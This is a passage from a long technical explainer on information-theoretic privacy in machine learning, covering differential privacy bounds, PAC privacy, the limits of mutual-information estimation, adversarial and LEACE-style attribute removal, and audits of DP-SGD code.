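The theorem is a poor way to obtain differential privacy, though it is useful for understanding it. Pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1 limits the information to 0.005 nats. Converting that limit back gives ε = 0 and δ = √0.01 = 0.1, whereas the usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. Reaching δ = 0.00001 would require a limit of 0.00000000005 nats. Allowing ε to rise above zero permits a smaller δ, but Cuff and Yu note that δ cannot fall below a positive threshold that depends on the information limit, v. Some loss is unavoidable, because a procedure that publishes a yes-or-no record 0.7% of the time, and otherwise publishes nothing, also stays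 within 0.005 nats.

The information version makes it easier to see why privacy losses accumulate slowly. If each release uses fresh noise, the limits in nats add up, so a hundred releases with ε = 0.1 reveal at most 0.5 nats about a record. This is close to the limit of 0.46 nats for a single release with ε = 1. The limit grows with the square of ε, so a limit a hundred times larger corresponds to an ε ten times larger.

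### One random record out of a million

Suppose a hospital picks one of its million discharge notes at random and publishes it with the patient's name. If each note contains 1,000 bits that nobody could have predicted, the publication reveals an average of 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 bits about each patient's note, yet one patient's entire note is exposed. Lowering the limit on this average does not solve the problem, because with ten million notes the average falls to 0.0001 bits and each publication still exposes one patient.

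Dwork and colleagues objected to this kind of lottery. Pure differential privacy rules it out at any ε, but approximate differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001 allows it, and so does a limit on mutual information.

A limit on the information about each record also fails to protect groups. Cuff and Yu describe a program that compares two records. Suppose that 1% of the time it publishes their common value if they match, or the word "different" if they do not. The rest of the time it publishes nothing. Someone who knows one record can learn only whether the other matches it, which is at most 0.01 bits of information on average. If the records match, someone who knows neither will learn their full contents 1% of the time, which is an average of 10 bits for records 1,000 bits long. Pure differential privacy would prevent this through group privacy.

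Cuff and Yu suggest that their definition's lack of group privacy may be an advantage. When applied to the whole dataset, group privacy limits how much a procedure can reveal about all n records together, and therefore how useful its output can be. Their definition sets no such limit unless the records or outputs can take only a limited number of values.

### Facts that several records share

Pure differential privacy can also fail to protect facts that many records repeat, such as the patient's HIV status in the hundred staff emails. Suppose the hospital publishes how many of its emails report that the patient has HIV, adding Laplace noise with a scale of 10 to achieve ε = 0.1. If the true count must be either 0 or 100, a reader who guesses "yes" whenever the published number is above 50 will be right 99.7% of the time. The limit on conditional information still holds, because a reader who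 had already seen 99 of the emails would learn nothing new from the published number.

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* gives limits on the information about the whole dataset X of n records:

- I(X;Y) ≤ ρn if the records are independent
- I(X;Y) ≤ ρn² for any dataset

Pure differential privacy gives ρ = ε²/2, and Gaussian noise gives ρ = sensitivity²/(2σ²). If records are independent, the chain rule splits the total information into n contributions of at most ρ each. If records are dependent, the proof treats the whole dataset as one group. Group privacy multiplies ε by n, and the information limit grows with the square of ε, so the total is at most n²ρ.

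At ε = 0.1, a model can reveal at most 0.5 nats in total about 100 independent records, but up to 50 nats about 100 copies of one record. A yes-or-no fact contains at most 0.69 nats, so once 12 records share it, the limit no longer guarantees that any of it stays secret. Most real data lie between these cases. For a hospital with 4,000 patients, the limit is 20 nats if the patients are unrelated and 80,000 nats if nothing is known about how their records are related. If the patients come from 1,000 unrelated families of four, a version of the theorem for independent groups gives a limit of 1,000 · 4² · 0.005 = 80 nats.

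The square in the second limit is unavoidable. Suppose everyone in a dataset gives the same answers to d yes-or-no questions, and a procedure publishes the average answer to each. If the averages are accurate, they reveal most of those d answers. A procedure limited to ρn² nats can therefore be accurate only if n is at least on the order of √(d/ρ), which is about 1,400 people for 10,000 questions at ε = 0.1. Adding Gaussian noise gives good accuracy with a number of people on that order, so no limit that grows substantially more slowly than n² can hold for all datasets.

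### Training records and current inputs

DP-SGD limits what the weights reveal about training records. The information bottleneck limits what a representation reveals about the current input, once training has fixed the weights. Achieving either limit, even perfectly, guarantees nothing about the other.

An encoder that copies the application form into the representation reveals everything on the form, yet it can have ε = 0 because a programmer can write it without using any training data. Conversely, a model can send every input to the same representation, which makes I(X;Z) zero, while its remaining weights contain a former patient's discharge note word for word. Anyone who obtains the weights can read the note.

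A designer can join the two ideas by applying local differential privacy to the encoder. The encoder must add enough randomness that, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set E of representations,

Pr[Z ∈ E | x] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Z ∈ E | x′].

This treats the current input as a dataset with one record. The first inequality then gives I(X;Z) ≤ ε · tanh(ε/2), and by the data-processing inequality the same limit applies to I(S;Z) for every sensitive attribute S that affects Z only through X. This requires no probe and no advance list of attributes.

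The guarantee also covers individual inputs. Another result of Cuff and Yu implies that the probability of any decision made from Z can differ between two inputs by at most tanh(ε/2), which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1. Unlike a limit on mutual information, this limit does not weaken when one kind of input is rare, as safety tests may be.

The disadvantage is that the encoder must also blur useful attributes. At ε = 0.1, the hospital could interview licensed nurses at most 5 percentage points more often than applicants without a licence. To interview 90% of the licensed and only 10% of the rest, tanh(ε/2) must be at least 0.8, so ε must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2. At that ε, the hospital could also interview 90% of the men and 10% of the women without violating the guarantee. The designer could train the encoder to reveal the licence rather than sex, but the protection for sex would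 then come from that training, and local differential privacy would add little. Zhao and colleagues met the same difficulty in their experiments with local differential privacy.

Large representations make the problem worse. If an encoder outputs 100 numbers, each between −1 and 1, changing the input can move them by up to 200 in total. At ε = 2.2, the Laplace method would add noise with a scale of about 90 to each number.

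### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, start from an attacker who wants to guess something. Maximal leakage is the factor by which seeing an output Y multiplies the probability of a correct guess about X. The attacker may be guessing X itself or any function of it, including a randomised one, and the measure uses whichever target gains most. When X and Y have a limited number of values, the factor is

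Σ_y max_x Pr(Y = y | X = x).

For randomised response, each of the two answers has a probability of at most 3/4, so these maximums sum to 1.5. An attacker who guessed correctly 50% of the time can now guess correctly 75% of the time.

*Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) expresses maximal leakage as the logarithm of this factor, which makes it comparable with the other measures. Under pure differential privacy, maximal leakage never exceeds ε, because each term in the sum is at most e^ε times the probability of the same output for a fixed input, and those probabilities add up to 1. The following table shows how much different procedures reveal about one record, in nats.

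| Procedure | Mutual information | Log of maximal leakage | Smallest pure ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Publishing one random 1,000-bit note in a million | 0.0007 | 679 | none |
| Publishing one random yes-or-no answer in a million | 0.0000007 | 0.000001 | none |

Maximal leakage detects the danger in publishing a randomly chosen note. Publication raises an attacker's chance of guessing a given patient's full note from one in 2^1,000 to about one in a million, because the hospital may have published that note. But the measure misses the same danger when the record is a yes-or-no answer. The attacker could already guess the answer correctly half the time, and a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it barely improves those odds.

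This is because maximal leakage still averages the attacker's success over all possible outputs. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, which measures leakage by the number of guesses an attacker needs, also studies a version for one particular output. Such a measure can register a disclosure no matter how unlikely it was.

### PAC privacy

Differential privacy requires a proof that covers every possible dataset. For neural networks this usually means using DP-SGD, which can greatly reduce accuracy. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) instead measures how much an algorithm's output varies across datasets like the one at hand, and adds noise based on that variation.

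"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The designer first specifies what would count as a successful attack, such as reconstructing a patient's age to within two years. The guarantee is that an attacker who knows the algorithm and the data distribution can succeed with at most a stated probability, whatever their computing power.

Mutual information connects the noise to this probability. Let p be the attacker's best chance of success before seeing the output Y, and q the chance afterwards. Then

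q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ I(X;Y).

The left-hand side is the divergence between two yes-or-no variables, the attacker's success after seeing Y and success before. Suppose each record is equally likely to be any of 100 values, so an attacker guesses one correctly 1% of the time. If I(X;Y) is at most 1 nat, seeing the output can raise that success rate to at most 36%. The limit is tighter if the dataset contains many independent records and the algorithm treats them all alike, because the attacker cannot learn much about every record from 1 nat. With 50 records, the limit falls to 6%.

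To set the noise, the designer does the following:

1. Choose a random sample of the available records, such as half of them.
2. Run the algorithm on the sample and save the output.
3. Repeat this many times, and estimate how much the outputs vary in each direction.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the output that will be released, with more noise in the directions that vary more.

If the output is a single number with variance V, adding noise with variance V/(2v) keeps the mutual information below v nats. The designer needs to be able to run the algorithm but doesn't need to know how it works.

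Xiao and Devadas tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, trained on random halves of a 70,000-image set. To keep the information within 1 nat, they needed noise with an average length of 3.7 across all 24,790 weights. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%. In another test, where they published the average of about 30,000 small colour photographs, their method needed noise of length 0.28, compared with 17.7 for a calculation that had to hold for every possible set of images.

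Much of this saving comes from giving up protection for unusual people. One nat is tiny as a total for 70,000 records, but it is enough to reveal whether one particular record was in the sample, since a yes-or-no fact carries at most 0.69 nats. Suppose a hospital publishes the average bill in a random half of its files, and one patient's bill is so large that including it or not accounts for nearly all the variation in that average. With v = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about a third of the shift this bill causes, so an observer could guess correctly whether the bill was in the sample about 92% of the time. With v = 0.02, the observer would be right about 58% of the time, but the noise would be seven times larger.

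The guarantee also depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker knows more than the distribution of the data, the designer has to limit the mutual information conditional on that extra knowledge, and so has to know what it is. Differential privacy does not require this. It also implies a form of PAC privacy, because an ε-differentially private procedure reveals at most ε²n²/2 nats about n records. Xiao and Devadas point out that PAC privacy does not generally imply differential privacy.

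Repeated runs are a practical obstacle. The more precise version of the method needs more runs as the number of values in the output grows, so a developer who can afford to train a large language model only once could not use it on the weights. Xiao and Devadas offer a version that takes less computation, but it required noise of length 3.94 for the photographs, 14 times as much as the more precise version. OODA Loop's *New method efficiently safeguards sensitive AI training data* describes a later version from the same research programme that also reduces computation. It reports that stable algorithms, whose predictions change little when the training data change slightly, are easier to make private. This fits how the method sets its noise, since outputs that vary less need less noise.

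### Information and generalisation

Stability also helps a model perform well on data it was not trained on. A model that depends heavily on particular training examples tends to do better on them than on new ones, and the difference is its generalisation gap. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) surveys research that measures an algorithm's stability by the mutual information between its training data and the model it produces.

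The best-known result of this kind is due to Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. Let D be a training set of n independent examples, W the trained weights, and suppose the model's loss on any example is between 0 and 1. Then

average generalisation gap ≤ √(I(D;W)/(2n)),

where the average is over training sets and the randomness of training. If the weights carry little information about the examples, the model cannot have fitted itself closely to their peculiarities.

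Pure differential privacy gives I(D;W) ≤ nε²/2. Combined with the limit for independent records, this means the average gap is at most ε/2, because the number of examples cancels out. If the hospital trains its hiring model with ε = 0.1 and the model makes mistakes on 10% of its training examples, it should make mistakes on at most about 15% of new applications from the same population. The formula gives no useful limit when ε is 2 or above, since it then permits a gap of 1, the largest possible. It also does not apply to training sets full of related documents.

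Good generalisation does not imply privacy. Suppose a learning algorithm stores one random note from a million independent patient notes and ignores the rest. If the note contains 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, the average gap between the model's error rates on training notes and new notes is at most √(693/2,000,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. Yet anyone with access to the weights can read one patient's note in full.

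## Can anyone verify that the information is gone?

Testing alone usually cannot verify that the information is gone. A test that recovers a secret from a model shows that the secret is there, but a test that recovers nothing may only mean that the tester used the wrong method. To establish that little information remains, a developer needs a proof about how the system works, such as the one behind DP-SGD. A programming error can mean that the proof does not apply to the model the developer trained, and tests are good at exposing such errors.

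### Estimating mutual information from samples

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much the hospital's representation Z reveals about a secret S. The auditor does not know the true probabilities and has only N example applications, each with its representation and the true value of S. The auditor needs a lower bound on I(S;Z) to show that the hospital leaks information about S, and an upper bound to clear it.

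If S is the applicant's sex, a lower bound is easy to get, because any probe that reliably beats guessing shows that some information is present. Long secrets are harder. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider every method that turns N samples into a number and, whatever the distribution, keeps that number below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. They prove that with 50 or more samples, at least 96% of the time, such a method returns at most

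2 ln N + 5 nats.

With a million samples, one can certify at most about 33 nats of mutual information, or 47 bits, even if Z contains a whole discharge note with 1,000 unpredictable bits. Certifying 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. If an auditor draws N notes from 100N² equally likely ones, probably no note will appear twice, so the sample looks like one from an unlimited supply. But a choice among 100N² notes has an entropy of only 2 ln N + 4.6 nats, and the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy. A method that must never overstate the information therefore cannot report much more than this amount. An auditor who plants random strings of a known length can do better, because they already know the entropy and can certify a large leak by training a decoder to recover the strings.

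Designers often estimate mutual information with neural networks, which offer no such guarantee. McAllester and Stratos found an error in a published proof that one popular estimator, MINE, needs only a moderate number of samples. They also tested several estimators on artificial data whose true mutual information was 106.3 nats, giving each 128 samples per training step. Those based on lower bounds returned between 4.9 and 62 nats. Their own method, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other, returned 104.2, but its result can be too high or too low. On pairs of unrelated news articles it returned −2.4 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. An error of that size hardly matters for a long document, but it is larger than the information in a person's sex, which is at most one bit.

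### A scrambled copy of the secret

An upper bound on I(S;Z) is harder to get than a lower bound, however short the secret is. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers. The encoder sets the first to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. It sets the second equal to the first if the applicant is a woman and to its opposite if the applicant is a man. Either number alone reveals nothing about the applicant's sex, but together they reveal it with certainty, so I(S;Z) is one bit. A probe that can multiply the numbers would be right every time, but a linear probe, which adds them with fixed weights, would learn from the usual training to answer "50%" for everyone.

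An encoder could also encrypt the applicant's sex, using a key stored in its weights and a fresh random number for each application. No feasible probe could then recover the applicant's sex without the key, yet the mutual information would still be one bit, because with a fixed key the representation determines the applicant's sex. Later layers of the same network could hold the key and use the attribute.

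No statistical method can avoid this problem without further assumptions. Suppose that all N representations in the auditor's sample are different, as they nearly always are when each contains hundreds of numbers. Sex may be independent of Z, or Z may determine it through a fixed rule chosen at random. Either way, the auditor sees a list of distinct representations with labels that look like coin flips. The mutual information between sex and Z is zero bits in the first case and one bit in the second. An upper bound that holds for every distribution must therefore almost always be one bit, a limit the auditor knew before collecting any data.

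The difficulty disappears if Z can take only a few values, because the auditor can then count how often each combination of values occurs. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula for the number of examples that guarantees a chosen precision. For a yes-or-no attribute and a yes-or-no output, about 270,000 examples are enough to estimate the information to within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. If the output has 100 possible values, the formula requires about 14 million. An auditor could check the hospital's final decisions this way, but not the representation behind them.

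### Networks without noise

For many networks, mutual information is not useful to estimate. A deterministic network always turns the same input into the same representation. If inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between input and representation, I(X;Z), is usually infinite, because a number with unlimited decimal places can distinguish infinitely many inputs. If there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, I(X;Z) is exactly 10 bits as long as no two inputs share a representation, however close together the representations are.

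The mutual information between a sensitive attribute S and the representation Z has the same defect. If every input X keeps its own representation, I(S;Z) equals I(S;X) both before and after training. A designer could shrink the number that encodes sex from ±1 to ±0.000001, which would make it nearly useless to the rest of the network without removing any information. Computers round numbers, but too finely to change this much.

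Researchers who wanted a finite, changing value therefore rounded the representation coarsely before measuring the information. If the 1,024 representations fall into 1,024 different bins, the measured information is 10 bits. If training gathers them into two tight, equal groups that each fit in one bin, it drops to 1 bit, even though the unrounded representation still distinguishes every input.

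This measurement led to a long dispute over whether deep networks compress their inputs without being explicitly trained to. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) described a first phase of training in which the network's errors fall quickly, and a longer second phase in which the randomness of gradient training makes each layer discard information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who was one of the inventors of the information bottleneck, thought that this compression helped explain why networks generalise. It would also have helped privacy, since ordinary training would remove much of the information the task did not need.

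Their networks used tanh, a function that squeezes every value to between −1 and 1. In 2018 Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiments with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), they found no compression phase and attributed the earlier result to tanh. Tanh crowds large values near −1 and 1, where rounding merges them, so the measured information can fall just because the weights have grown.

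However, Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that compression can occur with ReLU when the input contains information irrelevant to the task. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits.

The best explanation of the conflicting results comes from *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It shows that I(X;Z) is uninformative for a deterministic network, and that the rounded version measures how tightly the representations cluster. The researchers added noise inside the network to make the mutual information finite and meaningful. It fell during training when the representations of same-class inputs moved closer together. They also found evidence that this compression may not cause good generalisation. A later study with noisy layers, *Information Bottleneck Analysis of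 Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases seemed to vary between layers.

Training sometimes clusters similar inputs, but a developer cannot rely on it to remove a sensitive attribute. Two applicants in the same cluster may still have slightly different representations, and a probe can magnify the difference.

### Fresh probes recover removed attributes

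In adversarial removal, an encoder learns to defeat a probe trained alongside it. The probe's failure to beat guessing is not reliable evidence that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, using two collections of tweets. The encoder learned to predict either a tweet's sentiment (positive or negative) or whether it mentioned another user, while trying to remove the author's race, gender or age. For race, they had about 166,000 training tweets from the collection that Colombo and colleagues later used. For gender and age, they had about 160,000 from the other collection. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

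After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its representations of the same tweets. The new probe had the same design as the old one.

| Task | Attribute | New probe, no removal | New probe, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The original probe's accuracy was around 50% in every case. The new probe's accuracy of 63.1% implies that the representation carries at least 0.05 bits about race, where the original probe had indicated almost none. A likely reason is that the encoder was trained only against the original probe as it was at each step, whereas the new probe was trained on a fixed encoder.

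Overfitting does not explain the result. New probes also recovered the attributes from the training tweets, and on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, accuracy on race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Larger probes and stronger penalties helped in some cases and hurt in others. Training against five probes at once reduced accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its task. For some tweets, probes identified the attribute correctly in nearly every repetition of the experiment, and these tweets tended to contain rare words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the encoder did not see such words often enough to learn to hide them.

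A more determined attacker can recover more. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to classify faces by gender and tried to remove information about race from its last internal layer. A probe identified race correctly 62.2% of the time without removal and 53.3% after adversarial removal, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Accuracy on gender barely changed.

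They then developed an attack that they call de-censoring:

1. The attacker trains a separate network to recognise race from labelled photographs.
2. For each photograph, the attacker computes both the censored representation and the one from their own network.
3. They train a translator to turn the censored representation into an approximation of their own.
4. They train a probe to read race from the translator's output.

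The translator raised the probe's accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4%, reversing about two-thirds of the apparent effect of removal. It cannot have added information about the person in the photograph, by the data-processing inequality, so it put information that was already there into a form the probe could use. The attack gained only one percentage point against a penalty on estimated mutual information, but that penalty also limits what the representation keeps about the whole image.

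Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. Probes could still predict race from the classifiers' representations with about 61% to 62% accuracy. A developer could not have used those photographs to train a method for removing race, because everyone in them was of the same race. Removing information from the last layer also leaves earlier layers largely intact, so someone who has the whole network can attach a new classifier to one of them.

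### Information that a given probe can use

One reply is that secrecy only needs to hold against realistic attackers. In 2020 Xu and colleagues proposed a measure called usable information, which fixes a class of permitted probes, such as all linear ones, and asks how much the best of them gains from the representation:

usable information = H(S) − (lowest cross-entropy of any permitted probe).

If the class contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. In the example with two numbers, the usable information is zero for linear probes and one bit for probes that can multiply. The data-processing inequality no longer holds, because a later step that multiplies the numbers raises the usable information for linear probes from zero to one bit, and de-censoring works the same way.

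If the class of probes is simple enough, an auditor can estimate from a reasonable number of samples how much information those probes can extract. An encrypted copy that nobody can read does not affect the estimate, which is also meaningful for deterministic networks. But a low value does not protect against an attacker whose method is outside the class. If the aim is to stop the model itself from using an attribute, the class must include whatever the model's later layers can compute, which in a large language model is far more than a linear probe can.

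### Exact removal against linear probes

For linear probes, a developer can achieve exact removal with a formula and no adversarial training. Belrose and colleagues introduced the method, called LEACE, in 2023. Let c be the list of covariances between each number in the representation and the attribute, Σ the covariance matrix of the representation and μ its average. For a single attribute, LEACE replaces each representation x with

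x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

The fraction is the strength of the linear signal about the attribute in x, and the subtraction cancels that signal. Every number in the new representation then has zero covariance with the attribute, so for a yes-or-no attribute, both groups have the same average representation. A linear predictor that uses the representation can then do no better, by the usual measures of loss, than one that ignores it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) notes that of all formulas with this property, LEACE changes the representations least in average squared distance.

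LEACE would leave the scrambled two-number representation unchanged, because neither number has any covariance with sex. LEACE can also leave information behind in real networks. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied it to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models. On the data used to fit the formula, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the attacker also knew a second attribute of the person, a small neural network still scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

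The network's own later layers can also undo the removal. In the astronomy model, a linear probe after the first block of layers explained 90% of the variation in one property of the input, and LEACE reduced this to almost zero. After the next attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the input, a new linear probe explained 91%, almost the same as without any removal. The experiment does not show whether the later layers rebuilt the same signal or formed a different one.

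*LIBERTy* (2026) applies LEACE to three language models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, to estimate how much a diagnosis depends on a symptom. It compares each model's predictions before and after LEACE removes the linearly encoded information about the symptom. The comparison measures only the effect of that information, so a model whose predictions do not change may still depend on the symptom through information that LEACE left behind.

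Newer methods try to remove nonlinear information as well. *MANCE* (2026) describes Obliviator, which repeatedly retrains an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that keeps only some dimensions of the representation, and the attribute becomes harder to recover as fewer are kept. Neither method has an exact guarantee, of the kind LEACE has, against every probe in a large nonlinear class, so the evidence for both is again that attacks have failed to recover the attribute.

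The strongest of these tests use several kinds of attack. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of short biographies and race from representations of tweets, then trained three other types of probe from scratch. On the biographies, the probes identified gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, against 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. A separate classifier could still identify the person's profession about three-quarters of the time. On the tweet-mention task, one probe recovered race with 52.9% accuracy and another with 57.3%, against 50.1% for guessing, so a test using only the weaker probe would have underestimated the leak.

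### Turning an attack into a bound on epsilon

Adding a known amount of noise to a representation lets a developer calculate an upper bound on I(X;Z) instead of relying on an estimate. Differential privacy takes the same approach to training. Its ε is an upper bound that follows from the algorithm, so no one has to search for every possible attack. But this bound holds only if the code implements the algorithm correctly.

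A privacy audit tests this with a membership inference attack. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker says "yes" when the record was in the training data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often they say "yes" when it was not. "The attacker says yes" is an event that depends only on the model, so the definition of differential privacy limits it like any other:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

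Rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ)/FPR].

Any attack therefore gives a lower bound on the real ε. If that bound exceeds the developer's claimed ε, there is an error in the proof or the code.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this method on a variant of DP-SGD. Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, had reported 98.7% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.07, whereas Abadi and colleagues had needed ε = 8 to reach 97%. The audit looked at a setting with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21, and proceeded as follows:

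1. Choose a canary, an unusual record that should be easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in the corner.
2. Train 100,000 models on the ordinary data and another 100,000 on the same data plus the canary.
3. Measure each model's loss on the canary, and say "yes" if it is below 2.64. They had chosen this threshold with a separate set of models, so that the final count would be a fair test.
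4. Count the results. The attack said "yes" for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and for 174 of the others.
5. Allow for chance. With near certainty, the true positive rate was above 4.491% and the false positive rate below 0.274%.

With δ = 0.00001, the formula gives ε ≥ ln(0.0449/0.00274), or about 2.79. If ε were 0.21, as claimed, a false positive rate of 0.174% would limit the true positive rate to about 0.22%, far below the observed 4.9%. So many models were unnecessary, since a thousand would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

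The cause was a misplaced division. The program averaged the losses over a batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's gradient was 4,096 times smaller when the program clipped it. The clipping limit of 0.01 applied to these shrunken gradients, so one example could still change the batch's total by 0.01. The program added only enough noise to cover a change of 0.01/4,096, which was 4,096 times too little. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began correcting the noise. With the correct amount, the model was much less accurate.

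Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other programs. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) examines another, in which a program averages the gradients and clips only the average. This limits the length of the average but not how much of it comes from one example, so the guarantee fails completely. An ordinary audit gave a lower bound below 10, which could suggest that some privacy remained. The error was clear from comparing the attack's whole range of true and false positive rates with the range that the claimed noise would allow.

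### Looking inside the code

Repeated training takes a lot of compute, and an attack on the finished model does not show where the mistake is. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, instead examine the program as it runs. They run it once and record the input and output of each step that adds noise. Then they run it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, and force each of these steps to return its earlier output. Everything outside those steps should now be identical in both runs. If it is not, private data has leaked into a part of the program that was supposed to be independent of it. They also check whether the input to each noisy step changed by more than the sensitivity the programmer declared.

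An audit of 12 open-source libraries found 13 violations of differential privacy, even though it stopped at the first bug in each implementation. One program cleaned the data to limit its sensitivity but then computed its result from the original data. Another could set the noise to zero. Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, set the expected batch size using the exact number of training records, which is itself private under the add-or-remove definition. This leak matters mainly for small datasets, but a similar problem reported over two years earlier had still not been fixed.

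A clean result from this tool is not a proof. Cebere and colleagues point out that it covers only the datasets and program paths they tried, and that it could easily miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

### Audits from a single training run

Training a large language model thousands of times for an audit is impractical. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces how researchers reduced the number of runs to one by using many canaries at once. The auditor might create 1,000 canaries, flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, train one model and guess the result of every flip. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 1, each guess is right with probability at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%. An auditor who got 800 right would have strong evidence that the real ε was higher than 1.

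One-run audits often give very low lower bounds on ε. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), an image classifier trained from scratch had a proven ε of 8, but an audit with randomly chosen canaries gave a lower bound of only 0.148. With canaries designed using gradients, one auditing procedure gave bounds several times higher than those in earlier work. A low bound is therefore poor evidence that a model is much more private than its proof guarantees. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that audits have come within 30% of the proven ε in a wide range of settings, first with attackers who can choose the canary's gradient directly.

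One-run audits can still catch faulty code. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tested one on a faulty version of DP-SGD that divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it. The audit detected the error at every claimed ε, while an earlier one-run method detected it only when the claimed ε was small.

For language models, the result of an audit depends heavily on the choice of canary text. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes an audit that adds canaries to a collection of Enron emails, then fine-tunes a model on them all, with or without DP-SGD. Some canaries are passages written by a language model, chosen so that predicting each token of the ending is about as hard as guessing among 28 to 110 equally likely tokens. Others join two tokens that each occur once in the fine-tuning data but never next to each other, so if the model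 learns to predict the second after the first, it probably learned this from the canary.

The procedure can insert several copies of each canary, which makes the canary easier to detect but changes what the audit measures. If a model has ε = 2 for each record and a canary appears four times, group privacy allows an ε of up to 8 for the four copies together. An attack that showed an ε of 5 for that canary would therefore be consistent with the guarantee, but the same result for a single copy would prove the guarantee false.

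## Can a useful model avoid encoding a sensitive attribute?

A useful model can avoid encoding a sensitive attribute if the attribute is unrelated to the task. If the two are related, a representation that fully determines the answer must also carry whatever the answer reveals about the attribute, however the model is trained. Some researchers have hoped to hide every attribute other than the answer, a much stronger requirement that conflicts with usefulness whenever the correct answers are uncertain.

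### What the answer gives away

Let Y be the task's correct answer, S the sensitive attribute and Z the representation. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, prove that if Z keeps all the information about Y, then

I(S;Z) ≥ I(S;Y).

If Z keeps everything about Y, then H(Y|Z) = 0, so anyone who has Z can compute Y. By the data-processing inequality, Z must carry at least as much information about S as Y does. An encoder can reach this minimum by outputting only Y, if the input determines Y.

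In the hospital's pool, sex (S) and the nursing licence (Y) are balanced binary variables that agree for 80% of people. The licence therefore carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about sex, and any representation that shows who is licensed must carry at least that much. The information bottleneck kept this amount in the earlier example, so no other encoder that preserves the licence could keep less information about sex.

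Zhao and colleagues also work out the opposite extreme, where Z must carry no information about S at all. For yes-or-no variables, the most it can then provide about Y is

H(Y) − Δ · H(S),

where Δ is the difference between the two groups in how often Y is "yes". For the licence, Δ is 0.6 and the limit is 0.4 bits. The scheme that sorted applicants into three groups also provided 0.4 bits, so it was the best possible. Its middle group shows where the formula comes from. That group contains 60% of applicants, and within it every woman has a licence and no man does. The licence is then exactly as uncertain as the person's sex, which costs 1 bit for 60% of applicants.

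The table gives both extremes for balanced variables. The last column follows because a model with equal "yes" rates for two groups must make errors when their true rates differ.

| How often S and Y agree | Least information about S if Z keeps all of Y | Most information about Y if Z hides S | Best accuracy on Y if Z hides S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.8 bits | 90% |
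| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.4 bits | 70% |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 0.1 bits | 55% |

When the answer is only weakly related to the sensitive attribute, keeping the whole answer reveals very little about the attribute, but removing that information greatly reduces accuracy. At 60% agreement, the answer leaks only 0.03 bits, and eliminating the leak lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

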